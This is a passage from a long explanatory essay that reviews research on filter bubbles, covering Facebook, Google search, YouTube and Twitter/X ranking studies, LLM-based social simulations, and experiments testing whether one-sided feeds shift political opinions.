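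The sample may also be unrepresentative. *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), a follow-up to the study, reports that only 25 per cent of active American adults on Facebook gave an affiliation that the researchers could place as left, right or centre. Men and frequent users were more likely to do so. Preliminary analysis suggested that people with a weaker affiliation had more cross-cutting news at every stage, so the average user's feed may have been less one-sided than these figures suggest. The click data can also miss some reading, because someone can read a headline and summary without opening the article.

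### The disagreement over Facebook in 2020

González-Bailón and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more users, and included posts from pages and groups as well as friends. They reported that segregation was higher in the news people saw than in the news they could have seen, which would support premise 3. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the 2015 study and had since left Facebook, disputed this in a letter to *Science*.

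The disagreement is about whether to count visits to websites or to individual pages. The segregation index runs from 0, when liberals and conservatives visit the same places, to 1, when they never visit the same one. Suppose a video site hosts one left-wing video that only liberals watch and one right-wing video that only conservatives watch. The index is 0 if researchers count visits to the site, because both groups go there, and 1 if they count visits to each video.

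In Messing, González-Bailón and Lazer's exchange, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Messing pointed out that segregation rose after ranking when the researchers counted websites, but not overall when they counted pages. He argued that the page figures were better, and González-Bailón and colleagues had themselves warned that website figures understate segregation. In a longer post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing suggested that one reason for the difference may be that Facebook ranked links to mixed sites such as YouTube and Reddit lower than links to news sites, which would make the news people could have seen look artificially mixed.

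González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure was near zero because effects in opposite directions offset each other. Ranking increased segregation in news from other users and pages, and greatly reduced it in news from groups. They added that the uniformly conservative part of the audience grew after ranking under either way of counting. Messing accepted that segregation rose slightly for users and pages, and thought this roughly consistent with the 2015 result.

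Both sides also cited the experiment in which Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed. Messing noted that, compared with date order, ranking reduced political posts from like-minded sources. González-Bailón and Lazer noted that it increased like-minded posts overall. Both can be true because most posts are not political. A ranked feed could show a Republican more of her Republican cousins' holiday photographs and fewer of their posts about the election.

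On this evidence, Facebook's ranking in 2020 made some kinds of news in people's feeds more one-sided and others more mixed, with a small net effect. Whether it narrowed a person's feed depended on whether their news came from friends, pages or groups. According to Messing, liberals saw far more cross-cutting news in 2020 than in his earlier study of the 2014 feed, and conservatives saw less. He also mentions reports that Facebook decided to rank political content and news lower in 2021, so the 2020 figures may not describe the feed a year later.

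### What Google showed and what people chose

Pariser's BP story compared two friends' searches, and researchers soon began to make that comparison under controlled conditions. In a search audit, they set up several profiles, send the same query from each at about the same time, and compare the results. Any difference beyond ordinary fluctuation must come from what the search engine has inferred about the profile.

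Audits of this kind have found little sign of separate political worlds. In *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023), Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said that his group had never found Google strongly personalising results by party, in work going back to 2013. *Novelty in News Search*, a study of searches about the 2020 American elections, summarises earlier audits in the same way and adds that Google's results concentrate on a few news outlets. This is nearly the opposite of the private universe Pariser described, because if everyone sees the same few outlets, nobody is alone in a bubble, though the outlets left out may have reason to complain.

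The profiles created for audits lack the years of history that real users have, and real people do not type identical queries. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, instead had volunteers complete a survey and install a browser extension that saved the Google results they saw. The researchers collected results from 276 people in late 2018 and 459 people between April and December 2020, and recorded which results people followed and which other sites they visited. *Nature* published the final version in 2023, with slightly smaller samples.

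Each news site had a score from −1, if only Democrats shared its links on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The researchers then compared the average score of strong Republicans' news with that of strong Democrats' news.

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Google results on their screens | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Google results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
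| All news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap in Google's 2020 results was about as large as the difference between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The gap in the sites people visited that year was about as large as the difference between Fox News and Breitbart, which is further to the right. In both years, people's overall reading was more than three times as divided as the results Google showed them.

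Part of the small gap in results came from people typing different queries rather than from Google. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning results than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the wording of the searches. The evidence that people chose partisan links from a mixed page comes mainly from strong Republicans, who followed more right-leaning links than independents did even after the researchers accounted for the queries. Strong Democrats showed no consistent difference from independents in the links they followed.

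These findings are strong evidence against the story that opens Pariser's book, at least for American politics in 2018 and 2020. They do not transfer easily to social media, where a feed selects posts without a query from the user. A search engine would also gain little from guessing users' politics if they only wanted a polling station's opening hours. Since 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries above the links for many searches, so a study that recorded only links would now miss some of what people read.

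*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) groups the Google study with the 2015 Facebook study, because both found that individual choice mattered more than the filter, and contrasts them with González-Bailón and colleagues. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because in 2020 segregation on Facebook also rose further between what people saw and what they engaged with.

### Real viewers and bots on YouTube

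A feed is harder to audit than a search engine because there is no query to hold constant. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that platforms seldom let outsiders experiment on their users. Researchers have therefore used bots, programs that operate an account as a person would.

Early studies of YouTube used bots that each followed a rule, such as always clicking on the recommended video, and found that the recommendations were politically biased. But studies of real viewers found that people did not drift towards radical videos over time, and that what they watched on YouTube matched what they read elsewhere. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) argued that neither approach could isolate the filter's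 effect, because the bots had no real person to be compared with and the records of real viewers left out the recommendations that people had ignored.

The researchers had bots copy real people's viewing, then switched some of them to following YouTube's recommendations. They chose 125 viewers for the main experiment from a panel of Americans whose viewing was recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 32 watched almost entirely centrist news, and 93 watched varying amounts of far-right news. For each viewer, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. Another always chose the top video in the sidebar, a third picked at random from the sidebar, and a fourth picked at random from the homepage.

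The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was slight for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right material in the viewer's history. Homepage recommendations shifted viewing towards the centre the most. The gap stayed about the same over the 60 videos, so there was no sign of the spiral that a crude click-counting filter would produce.

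In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos within about 30 videos, whether the bot had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage took longer to change, especially for bots with the longer history. YouTube viewers can apparently leave a narrow feed if they want to, though they may keep seeing traces of their old habits on the homepage.

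Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap between the bots to the viewer's own preference. This is only partly right, because the real person made those choices while seeing YouTube's recommendations, and had probably done so for years. The experiment compares a person using the filter with the filter running alone, so it cannot show what the same person would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

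A feed can become less partisan without becoming more balanced. If a far-right viewer's recommendations drift from politics to cookery, their average moves towards the centre, but the viewer has still seen no argument from the left. The main experiment included no far-left viewers. It is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube was steering people to extremes in 2021 and 2022, but not against the same claim about earlier years, because YouTube made substantial changes to its recommendations in 2019.

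### Clusters without a personalised filter

Like-minded groups are poor evidence for a filter bubble if they can also form where no software predicts anyone's interests. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested this with a simulated platform. They created 500 users from the profiles of real people in an American election survey, which listed their age, income, religion, party and interests, and had a language model decide what each user did. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone.

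Each user's feed had ten posts. Five came from accounts the user followed, and five came from strangers, chosen because many people had reposted them. This filter was not personalised, since it favoured the same popular posts for every user.

The users sorted themselves by party anyway. The researchers measured this with the E–I index, which is the number of links between groups minus the number inside them, divided by the total. It runs from −1, when all links stay inside a group, to 1, when all of them cross. The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 92 of every 100 links joined people on the same side. The sorting did not weaken when the researchers showed strangers' posts in date order instead of by popularity, and it barely changed when they gave extra prominence to posts from the opposing party. The best of their six interventions, which favoured posts that showed empathy and reasoning,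 raised the index only to −0.74, or about 13 links in 100 across party lines.

The clustering probably comes from how people decide whom to follow. A simulated Democrat who sees a post they agree with follows its author. That author's posts and reposts then fill half the feed, and through them the user finds more like-minded people. This clustering does not require a ranking system that knows the user's politics.

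It is uncertain how far this applies to real people. On Facebook in 2014–15, one in five of a typical liberal's friends who stated an affiliation was conservative, so the simulated users stuck to their own side much more. Some of the difference is expected, since Facebook friends come from school, family and work, while the simulated users chose strangers. But a language model told to play a Republican may also follow Republicans more consistently than a real Republican would.

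Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. In their own simulations, small design choices had large effects. In a game where players choose whether to cooperate, reformatting a character description without altering its meaning changed one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. In their simulation of an echo chamber, the measures of polarisation depended on how they had set up the network of users. However, Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic runs with two other language models and got the same broad pattern, so their result is less likely to be a fluke of wording. Their simulation is reasonable evidence that like-minded clusters can form without a personalised filter, but it doesn't measure how much a personalised filter would add.

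### When the software suggests the friends

The Facebook studies start from the posts that a user's friends, pages and groups have shared, and measure what ranking removes. They attribute the make-up of that pool to the user or to social life. But Facebook also suggests people to befriend, pages to like and groups to join. If it suggests people like those a user already knows, some of the pool's one-sidedness comes from software too.

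Messing now accepts this objection to his own study, writing that its conclusion about individual choice ignored the possible influence of friend recommendations. González-Bailón and colleagues similarly describe their pool as the result of both social and algorithmic processes.

A rough calculation shows how much the software's effect could depend on friend suggestions. In the 2015 figures for liberals, the cross-cutting share fell by about 23.5 points between random sharing and clicks. Friends account for 21 of those points, ranking for about 1.5 and clicks for about 1. If friend suggestions caused a tenth of the friends' part, the total due to software would rise from 1.5 points to 3.6. If they caused a third, it would be 8.5. Nobody knows the right fraction. A later section describes experimental evidence that ranking can change whom people follow, but that evidence is not from Facebook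 in 2014.

The estimate can also overstate the filter's effect. Facebook's ranking used people's past clicks, so some of the 1.5 points reflects what liberals had chosen to read the month before.

The 2020 experiment with chronological feeds could measure how ranking affects a given pool of posts. It could not measure how the software shapes that pool, because participants had already built up their lists of friends and pages. A cleaner test would vary both the suggestions and the ranking from the day people open their accounts, and track them for years. The literature review for the Royal Society, which found "no support for the filter bubble hypothesis", has much the same limit. Its conclusion is close to what the data show for search results and the ranking of friends' posts, apart from small effects. It is harder to defend for the whole system, because so few studies have measured the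 suggestions.

The friends' part of the calculation has also become less important. González-Bailón and Lazer noted in 2023 that Facebook had begun to add posts chosen purely by algorithm to people's feeds, whether or not the reader followed the source. X does this too. The filter alone decides whether a stranger's post enters the pool, based on the reader's past behaviour. It also selects much more strictly than Facebook did in 2014.

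None of the studies in this section measured TikTok, whose main feed is mostly videos from strangers, or X's current feed. They are good evidence that ranking friends' posts did not by itself make Facebook one-sided, and that Google did not hide the other side's news. They are much weaker evidence about feeds with few friends in them, where the filter is most likely to narrow what readers see more than their own choices would.

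## Ranked feeds that show hostile posts from the other side

In the earlier example, a ranking that rewards replies can favour a post the cyclist wants to rebut, so engagement is not always a sign of agreement, contrary to Pariser's second premise. A filter trained on her furious replies may show her more of what angers her. Her feed would then contain more from the other side than the accounts she follows would supply, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the premise.

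### What Twitter's ranking selected in 2023

Smitha Milli and five colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023, a few months before it became X, and published the results in 2025 as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In the study, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feeds, hiding the tweets while collecting them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order. Some people took part more than once, which gave 1,730 sets of answers.

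For each tweet, participants said whether it was political and, if so, which way it leaned and whether its author was hostile to the other side. A hostile tweet could therefore come from an ally attacking the other party or an opponent attacking the reader's own. Participants also said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

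In the chronological feed, 52 per cent of political tweets expressed anger and 37 per cent expressed hostility to the tweeter's opponents. In the ranked feed, the figures were 62 and 44 per cent. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the same tweets from their text, so the readers' own prejudices probably don't explain the result.

The preprint of the study breaks the political tweets down by the reader's politics. The table adds up its categories.

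| Political tweets, as readers judged them | Left-leaning readers: chronological | Left-leaning readers: ranked | Right-leaning readers: chronological | Right-leaning readers: ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the reader's own side | 49% | 50% | 42% | 44% |
| Moderate | 43% | 34% | 37% | 35% |
| From the other side, not extreme | 6% | 10% | 17% | 13% |
| From the far end of the other side | 2% | 6% | 4% | 8% |

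For left-leaning readers, ranking roughly doubled the share of tweets from the other side, from 8 to 16 per cent, mostly replacing moderate tweets. For right-leaning readers, the share stayed at 21 per cent, but tweets from the far left doubled while milder left-wing ones became rarer. Both groups therefore saw more extreme tweets from the other side. The right-leaning figures come from only 188 people, and readers may label a tweet extreme because it annoys them.

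Some of the change may have causes other than the algorithm learning what provokes people. The ranked feed included tweets from accounts people didn't follow, which the chronological feed did not. Milli and colleagues also cite a report by the newsletter Platformer, published during the study, that Elon Musk had created a special system to show people all his tweets first. If left-leaning participants counted his tweets as right-wing, some of the extra posts they saw from the other side could be his.

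By their own report, 38 per cent of the political tweets in the ranked feed left people feeling worse or much worse about the other side, compared with 34 per cent in the chronological feed. People gave their reactions to single tweets straight after reading them, so these figures do not show a lasting change in attitude.

Readers of the ranked feed reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the feed to make readers happier and less angry, since Twitter tested its rankings partly by whether people came back.

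The ranking was also poor at choosing the political tweets people wanted. Participants wanted 65 per cent of all tweets in the ranked feed, slightly more than the 63 per cent they wanted in the chronological one. Among political tweets, the share they wanted was lower in the ranked feed (56 per cent, against 60 in the chronological one), and the share they did not want was higher (22 per cent, against 16). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so people can evidently spend longer on a feed even when they like its political tweets less.

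### Personal values and replies on X

Milli and colleagues could not say which kind of engagement produced these results. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the answer in people's values. They recruited 715 active American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each completed a survey on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, protecting nature and following rules, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

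A browser extension collected each person's Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their ranked For You feed. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You. Because they compared only posts from followed accounts, strangers' posts cannot explain the results, though they might explain those of the Twitter study.

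The researchers used a rank correlation to compare a person's values with those the ranking favoured. It is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if one list reverses the other. Suppose someone ranks caring first, then nature, freedom, tradition and rules, while her feed favours freedom first, then rules, nature, caring and tradition. The correlation is −0.2, so the feed's order matches hers slightly less well than a random order would on average.

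People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The correlation between their own values and those the ranking favoured was −0.15. The table shows how this second correlation differed by party, along with the values in the posts people engaged with during the next 24 hours.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
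|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values users thought the ranking favoured | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, which fits Pariser's premise, but replies did not. A filter that learned only from likes would probably favour posts people agree with, but giving replies a large weight can shift it towards posts they disagree with. The Stanford HAI article's claim that users engage more with content they disagree with is too strong, since replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement.

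Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats more often reply to posts that conflict with their values, the ranking learns from this and shows them more such posts, and they reply again. The evidence for this loop is thin. The personal engagement data contain 961 labelled actions by 149 people, and perhaps only about 65 of those actions were replies. The researchers say an experiment still needs to test the mechanism.

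Other users' behaviour may also be a cause. The likes, reposts and replies that posts received across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A ranking that learned from the whole platform could therefore show Democrats posts that fit their values poorly, even if they never replied to anyone.

The ranking most favoured posts expressing conformity to rules, security and tradition, and it pushed down posts about caring, dependability and concern for others. A second round of the study found a similar gap between the parties, with a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The gap therefore looks real, but the Republican correlation is small and could be positive or negative. These figures do not measure how many opponents people see, because people in either party can post about the same values. For example, a Democrat who ranks tradition low may see more posts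 about tradition from other Democrats.

### Meeting an argument and meeting an insult

In 2023, left-leaning Twitter users saw a larger share of posts from the other side in their ranked feeds than in their chronological ones. That is good evidence against the claim that engagement ranking always hides the other side. But counting posts by party does not measure their quality, as in the earlier case of the reader who saw only the silliest posts from the right. For a supporter of the cycle lane, the shopkeeper's count of her customers and a post calling all cyclists parasites would both count as posts from the other side, though only the first gives him a reason to rethink the plan.

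A ranking that rewards replies could fill a feed with hostile posts from the other side. Suppose 1,000 opposing posts compete for ten places. Fifty are insults and 200 are careful arguments, and a reader has a 6 per cent chance of replying to an insult but only a 2 per cent chance of replying to anything else. If replies alone decide the ranking, insults fill all ten places, although they make up only 5 per cent of the opposing posts. X's ranking also counts the chance that the reader taps "not interested", which would push some insults down, so the result there would be less extreme.

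Pariser could fairly claim that this supports part of his complaint, that little in his own feed challenged his assumptions. A feed full of opponents can still be a filter bubble if it leaves out their careful arguments. However, neither study measured the quality of arguments. Milli and colleagues showed that the ranked feed contained more hostility and more extreme opponents, which makes a loss of good arguments plausible but does not prove it.

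### Paying people to follow the other side

More posts from the other side would be welcome, even if many were unpleasant, if contact with opponents reliably softened people's views. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested whether it does in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group $11 each to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them in advance what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side.

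To check that participants were reading the messages, the researchers paid them up to $18 more to answer weekly questions about the content. The account also posted an animal picture twice a day and deleted the pictures before each weekly survey, which asked people to identify the animal. About 65 per cent of the Democrats and 57 per cent of the Republicans accepted the offer.

At the end, everyone again answered ten questions about policy, which gave a score on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who had received the offer were 0.12 points more conservative than those who had not. Democrats were 0.02 points more liberal, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate for the 53 Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly was 0.60 points, but it assumes that the whole effect fell on those 53 people, out of 316 who received the offer.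 The number is larger because the same small effect is divided among fewer people, so it is not separate evidence that closer reading had a larger effect, though people often quote it that way.

Bail and colleagues could not say why Republicans' views shifted. The messages came from prominent people and organisations, who tend to be more partisan than ordinary voters, and Republicans may have resented them as members of an elite. Participants may also have reacted to seeing more political content, whatever its viewpoint. The accounts picked messages at random, so the experiment does not show how people respond to the posts that an engagement ranking would choose.

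Later studies suggest that backlash is less general. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found few backlash effects, even with strongly partisan material. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from opposing outlets reduced affective polarisation. That result is compatible with Bail and colleagues' finding, because the Facebook experiment measured feelings about the other party, while Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy. Someone can come to think conservatives are decent people and still become more liberal on immigration. In a third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, people who saw more cross-cutting content and less incivility showed no measurable change in attitudes.

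The source and tone of the messages may explain some of these differences, since news outlets report events and politicians' tweets mostly argue for a position. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines*, a review, notes that meeting opponents in person tends to moderate people's views, but that this does not appear to happen online. A rival met in person is usually also a colleague or neighbour, whereas a feed may show only a name and an angry sentence.

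### Törnberg's account of sorting

Petter Törnberg, who also co-wrote the simulated-platform study in the previous section, argues in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) that digital media divide people by bringing them into contact with others outside their local circle. This is the opposite of the echo-chamber explanation, which blames isolation. He uses "sorting" to mean that differences that used to cut across party lines come to follow them.

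Suppose a country has two towns, each with 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats. People copy their neighbours, so everyone in the first town supports the Reds at football and everyone in the second supports the Blues. Every fan shares a team with people who vote the other way. Then people start to copy strangers across the country who vote as they do, and Republicans settle on the Reds and Democrats on the Blues. Each team still has 100 fans, each party still has 100 voters, and nobody has changed their mind about tax, but no one shares a team with a political opponent any more.

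Törnberg studied this with a model in which simulated people have a party and other traits, prefer to interact with people like themselves, and adopt traits from those they meet. When they meet only their neighbours, each place develops its own mixture of traits, so members of the same party differ from place to place. When they can meet anyone, traits line up with party across the whole population, even though each meeting makes two people more alike. The University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022) gives the example of a Mississippi Republican who once had more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican, but comes to think of himself simply as a Republican.

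The account fits the evidence that people meet many opponents online, and it explains how people can come to dislike each other more without disagreeing more. In an interview with Hendrix (2022), *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Törnberg also rejected the argument that social media cannot be polarising because echo chambers are rare. Their rarity rules out only one possible cause of polarisation. He accepted that some sites, such as the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, work as echo chambers.

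But Törnberg's model supports the claim that hostile posts do harm less than it first seems to. People in the model become sorted by copying similar people who live far away, and those people are mostly allies. In the towns example, a feed of friendly Republicans would sort a Republican just as well as a feed that added furious Democrats, perhaps better. Törnberg also says that contact between the parties online is more often conflict than debate, and that this conflict hardens party identities. That is a separate claim, and the small change in how people felt after reading Twitter's ranked tweets fits that claim better than the model does.

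The model also cannot show how much of today's division comes from digital media. *What Contributes to Affective Polarization in Networked Online Environments?* (2025) criticises Törnberg's models for leaving out many other simultaneous causes. Törnberg told Hendrix that no conclusive scientific answer is possible, because nobody can observe the same society without its media. He added that American politics in the 1950s and 1960s was calmer partly because it excluded questions about some people's rights, so a less polarised country is not always fairer.

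### Ranking by what readers say they want

If engagement ranking shows people hostile tweets they don't want, the obvious remedy is to ask what they do want. Milli and colleagues tried this with the tweets they had already collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want to see them. They then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random.

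The new feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranked feed, and its readers reported feeling happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. It was also no better than Twitter's ranking at improving how readers felt about either side.

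Here the two aims of filtering conflict, because the feed contained less of what readers considered noise but also less from the other side. The readers' answers don't show whether this is a loss, because a "no" doesn't record the reason for it, just as a tap on "not interested" doesn't. Milli and colleagues add that their pool of tweets was small and that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of it. People might welcome civil tweets from opponents if the pool contained more of them.

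The researchers reduced the conflict by changing how they broke ties. Participants wanted about 64 per cent of the tweets they saw, or roughly twelve for every ten places in the feed, so tie-breaking affected which tweets appeared. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and showed people no more of their own side than the other feeds did. This result comes from rearranging tweets after the fact, and nobody used the feed.

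People may still prefer their own political side after careful thought. Earlier work on Facebook found that ranking posts by stated preference reduced the share from people of the reader's own race or religion. Milli and colleagues contrast this with their own finding that such ranking increased the share from the reader's own political side. On reflection, people may be comfortable favouring their own party even if they would be embarrassed to favour their own race.

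There is still a strong case for using stated preferences in ranking. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service.

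Epstein and colleagues have built a browser extension that reorders X's feed by the values a person states. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested such feeds and found no correlation between the order based on people's chosen values and X's own order. According to Stanford HAI, Epstein warned that such feeds could do little more than echo personal tastes.

How researchers ask people about their feeds may matter as much as whether they ask. Milli and colleagues asked about one tweet at a time. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults considered the balance of perspectives across their whole feeds. Someone might say no to each of ten opposing tweets but, when asked about the whole feed, still want a few opposing tweets in it.

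## Whether a one-sided feed changes people's opinions

People with one-sided feeds often hold strong political opinions, but that is weak evidence for Pariser's fourth premise, that seeing one side changes what people think. A committed socialist may have filled her feed with socialists because she already agreed with them. To learn whether feeds change opinions, researchers have to alter the feeds of randomly chosen people and later compare their opinions with those of people whose feeds didn't change.

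Most teams that have tested this found small changes in opinion or none, over periods from about twenty minutes to three months. On X, however, seven weeks of the ranked feed moved some users' views to the right. This is good evidence that a feed can persuade people, but weaker evidence that personalised bubbles do.

### Cutting like-minded posts on Facebook

The typical American Facebook user in 2020 got about half of their posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, according to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues also measured how much that share varied from person to person. They used data on all active adult users in the United States, and Facebook software estimated each person's politics.

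| Share of a user's feed from like-minded sources | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 23.1% |
| 25–50% | 25.6% |
| 50–75% | 30.6% |
| More than 75% | 20.6% |

About one user in five had a feed that matched the popular idea of an echo chamber. Since 231 million Americans used Facebook each month, that is more than 45 million people. Political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of the median user's feed, and news 6.7 per cent.

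The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 users who had agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen half. This included non-political posts, such as holiday photographs, because the researchers thought that these could also remind people which side they were on. They chose the strongest reduction that would not leave some users with a nearly empty feed.

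| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Feed with fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Like-minded posts fell by about a third, but more of the freed space went to sources in the political middle than to the other side. People also partly resisted the change, becoming more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw and less likely to react to each post from the other side.

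Nyhan and colleagues surveyed the participants twice before the change and three times during it. After the election they compared the two groups on eight measures, including affective polarisation, how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims about the election. For seven of the eight, the estimated effect was at most 0.03 standard deviations in either direction. In a group of a hundred people ranked by their views, a shift of 0.03 would move the person in the middle past about one other. The eighth estimate, for voting and opinions of candidates, was 0.056. People who saw fewer like-minded posts sided slightly more consistently with their own party, the opposite of what Pariser's premise predicts, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

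The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight measures. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, and none of the 272 estimates was significant.

This is strong evidence that the change had no measurable effect, but the change was smaller than it sounds. A typical participant saw 143 like-minded posts a day with an ordinary feed and 92 with the altered one. If politics made up the same share of their feeds as of the median user's, only three or four of the 51 missing posts were political.

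A much larger cut to a different kind of content had a similar result. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), researchers reduced posts from untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. They found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or political polarisation, even among people who had previously seen the most such posts.

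### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Nyhan and colleagues made feeds less one-sided because they thought it would be unethical to make them more one-sided. They warned that the two changes might not have equal and opposite effects, since removing like-minded posts may not undo the effects of years of seeing them. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested more one-sided recommendations on a small scale in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports four experiments with 8,883 participants.

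The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos on a single issue, which was gun control in the first experiment and the minimum wage in the others. In the first three experiments, each person started with a video the researchers chose, then picked each next video from four recommendations, up to five in total. People with liberal or conservative views on the issue started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

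The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two recommenders. The balanced one always offered two liberal and two conservative videos. The slanted one offered three videos from the same side as the video the person had just watched, and one from the other side. The average visit lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the visit and again straight after it, and their answers were scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

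The slanted recommender changed what people watched but rarely changed their opinions. Compared with the balanced recommender, it raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by about 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by about 12. Only two comparisons showed a significant effect on opinions, both in the third experiment. Conservatives who had the slanted recommender ended 0.03 points further to the right on the scale, and moderates who started with a conservative video ended 0.05 points further right. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 points, so a large effect would have shown up.

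However, the two recommenders produced more similar viewing than "three against one" suggests, because the slant follows the last video watched. Suppose a viewer starts with a liberal video and picks at random. With the slanted recommender, her first choice has a 75 per cent chance of being liberal, but if she picks the conservative video, the next set leans conservative. The chance of a liberal video is therefore 62.5 per cent for her second choice, about 56 for the third and 53 for the fourth. The average is about 62 per cent, against 50 per cent with the balanced recommender, and that 12-point gap comes to about half a video over four choices. For the liberals in the experiment, the gap was 6 points, or about a quarter of a video.

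Larger contrasts did have some effect. Among moderates with the slanted recommender, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. With the balanced recommender, the first video made no detectable difference. This slightly supports Pariser, because the first video mattered more when the software kept recommending others like it.

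In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos. Some watched a sequence that became steadily more extreme, as in the popular story of the "rabbit hole", and others watched one that stayed equally extreme throughout. The rising extremity had no effect on opinions. But moderates who watched a liberal sequence ended up with modestly different views from those who watched a conservative one.

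Twenty-three minutes of exposure is long for this kind of research. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of persuasion experiments in the journal that published their study and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. But people watch YouTube for years, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out slow effects or effects on a small group of vulnerable people. They also did not personalise the recommendations to anyone's viewing history.

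### News articles matched to the reader's politics

In *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) came closer to Pariser's description by using a recommender that knew readers' politics. They collected thousands of real news articles about migration from mainstream and partisan outlets in Germany and the United States, and removed the outlets' names. In each country, they first asked a separate group of people to rate some of the articles. They used these ratings to train the recommender on the preferences of people on the left, in the centre and on the right, and of people with little interest in politics.

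In the main experiments, 1,786 Germans and 1,306 Americans saw the openings of six articles and chose one to read, then repeated this with six more until they had read five. A random third received articles that people with similar politics had liked. Another third received an even mixture of articles liked by people with similar and with different politics. The recommendations for these two groups also took account of what the reader had already picked. The rest received articles at random.

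Straight after reading, participants answered twelve questions about immigration. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the neutral midpoint, so someone who became more hostile to immigration and someone who became more welcoming could both count as more polarised.

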